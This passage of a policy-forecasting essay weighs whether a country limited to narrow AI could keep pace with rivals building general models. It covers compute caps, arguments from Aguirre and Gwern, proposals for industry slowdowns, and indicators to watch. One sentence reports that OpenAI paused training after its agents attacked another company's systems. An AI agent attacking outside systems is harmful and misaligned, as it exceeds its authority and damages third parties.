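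A cap on computation alone would not completely stop general models from improving, because their algorithms would keep getting better. But specialised systems would benefit from most of the same advances, so general models would have no obvious way to catch up.

If only one side accepted the freeze and its rivals kept improving at the recent pace of about 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, its general models would be about 28 points behind after two years. That is more than three-quarters of the gap between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5.

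### Would narrow AI be good enough?

Falling behind matters less if narrow systems can already provide most of what people want from AI. In Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future*, Aguirre argues that people would lose "surprisingly little" by stopping short of superhuman general AI. He says the world already has physicists and biologists, and needs better tools for them more than it needs artificial replacements. He accepts that slower progress on cures for some diseases would be a real drawback. But a country that waits can still get those benefits later, whereas it could never undo a catastrophe.

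This is a stronger argument for Aguirre's own plan than for a strict ban. His Tool AI includes general models at about human level, and he relies on them to understand users' requests. Without them, the biologist would have AlphaFold but no assistant to search the literature or write the analysis code.

He also rejects the idea that a country has to keep up to stay secure. In his view, superintelligence would take power from whichever country built it, so the winner of the race would gain nothing. He would rather the US government paid for provably secure software, chips with built-in controls and AI tools for scientists.

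If he is right, a country that allows only narrow AI could safely let its rivals get ahead at the highest levels of capability. But general models already give their owners advantages well below those levels. A country without a model like OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber would have to hope that rivals who found flaws in its software reported them instead of using them. Software proven free of such flaws would be a good defence, but rewriting a country's important software would take years, and general models are among the best tools for doing it, as the VeriContest proofs showed.

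The essayist Gwern Branwen made the best-known case against relying on tools in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He argued that a system that chooses its own actions will also learn better than one that only gives advice, because it can decide which data to collect and which calculations are worth doing. People who let AI act would then outcompete people who approve every step. In trading and cyber defence, for example, a human who has to approve each move is too slow.

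Gwern's argument is about agents, and an agent can be narrow, like a self-driving car. His argument is therefore stronger against a rule that keeps humans in charge of each decision than against a rule that limits AI to one field at a time. Narrow agents have trouble when a job spans several fields. Launching a drug, for example, requires chemistry, trial design, regulation and marketing, and a decision about one affects the others.

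Narrow AI would probably be good enough for science that depends on a few well-defined predictions, and for public services where testing matters more than the ability to do many tasks. It would be a poor substitute for general AI in software, law and office work, which account for a large share of current demand for AI.

### Are rivals likely to slow down?

A narrow-only country could keep up for much longer if its rivals chose to slow down, and in September 2026 several leading developers said that the industry should. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* reports that Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the first, which Altman promised to match at OpenAI. These commitments allow outside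 inspection but don't limit how fast models improve.

The US government showed no wish to impose a limit either. Later that month President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution*. The United States and China did agree to hold talks, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, but that is much less than agreeing to a cap that each side can verify.

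Pauses by individual companies have been too short to matter much. In August OpenAI said it had paused some training for two weeks after its agents attacked another company's systems. Even if every developer had stopped all work for those two weeks, a year's growth would have been about 13.5-fold instead of 15-fold. A three-month stop would have cut growth to about 7.6-fold, which would matter if it happened every year.

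Epoch AI's index also showed no sign of a slowdown up to September 2026. The 15-fold figure for *g* may be too low, because it predates the faster progress that came with reasoning models. If ln(*g*) had doubled, as the pace of progress on the index roughly did, the 17-month lead would shrink to about six months. Some of the new training methods would help narrow systems too, so the lead would probably shrink by less than that.

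### Signs that should change a forecast

| What to watch | Better for narrow-only rules | Worse for narrow-only rules |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | The best score rises by much less than 14 points a year, for at least a year | The pace holds or increases |
| Largest training runs | Computation stops growing | It keeps growing by a factor of 4 or 5 a year |
| Text specialists | New ones stay ahead for more than a year | Their leads shrink below five months |
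| Proteins and tables | General models without specialist tools stay far behind | One of them comes close to the specialists |
| International agreements | The United States and China accept a numerical cap and checks on chips | Talks produce only statements |
| Chip controls | New chips carry working location checks or licences | Rivals make or smuggle enough chips without them |

A change in the growth of general models should affect a forecast most, because the formula is very sensitive to *g*. One quarter with little progress would be weak evidence of such a change, since general models improve in jumps. A sudden rise on one test would also be weak evidence, because it may only mean that a laboratory has added that field to its training.

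A forecaster should also check whether a general model relied on a specialised system. If it can predict protein shapes accurately without calling AlphaFold, narrow systems have lost their lead in one of the fields where it was safest, and they could soon lose it in others.

Another useful test, which any large laboratory could run now, would be to use a general model to produce training data for a single field, such as contract law, and train a small model on nothing else. If the small model came close to the general model on real contracts and failed at everything else, a country could have useful narrow AI in a text-based field while keeping its general models locked away. If the small model kept failing on contracts because they mention medicine, engineering and tax, narrow-only rules would be far more damaging than their supporters hope.
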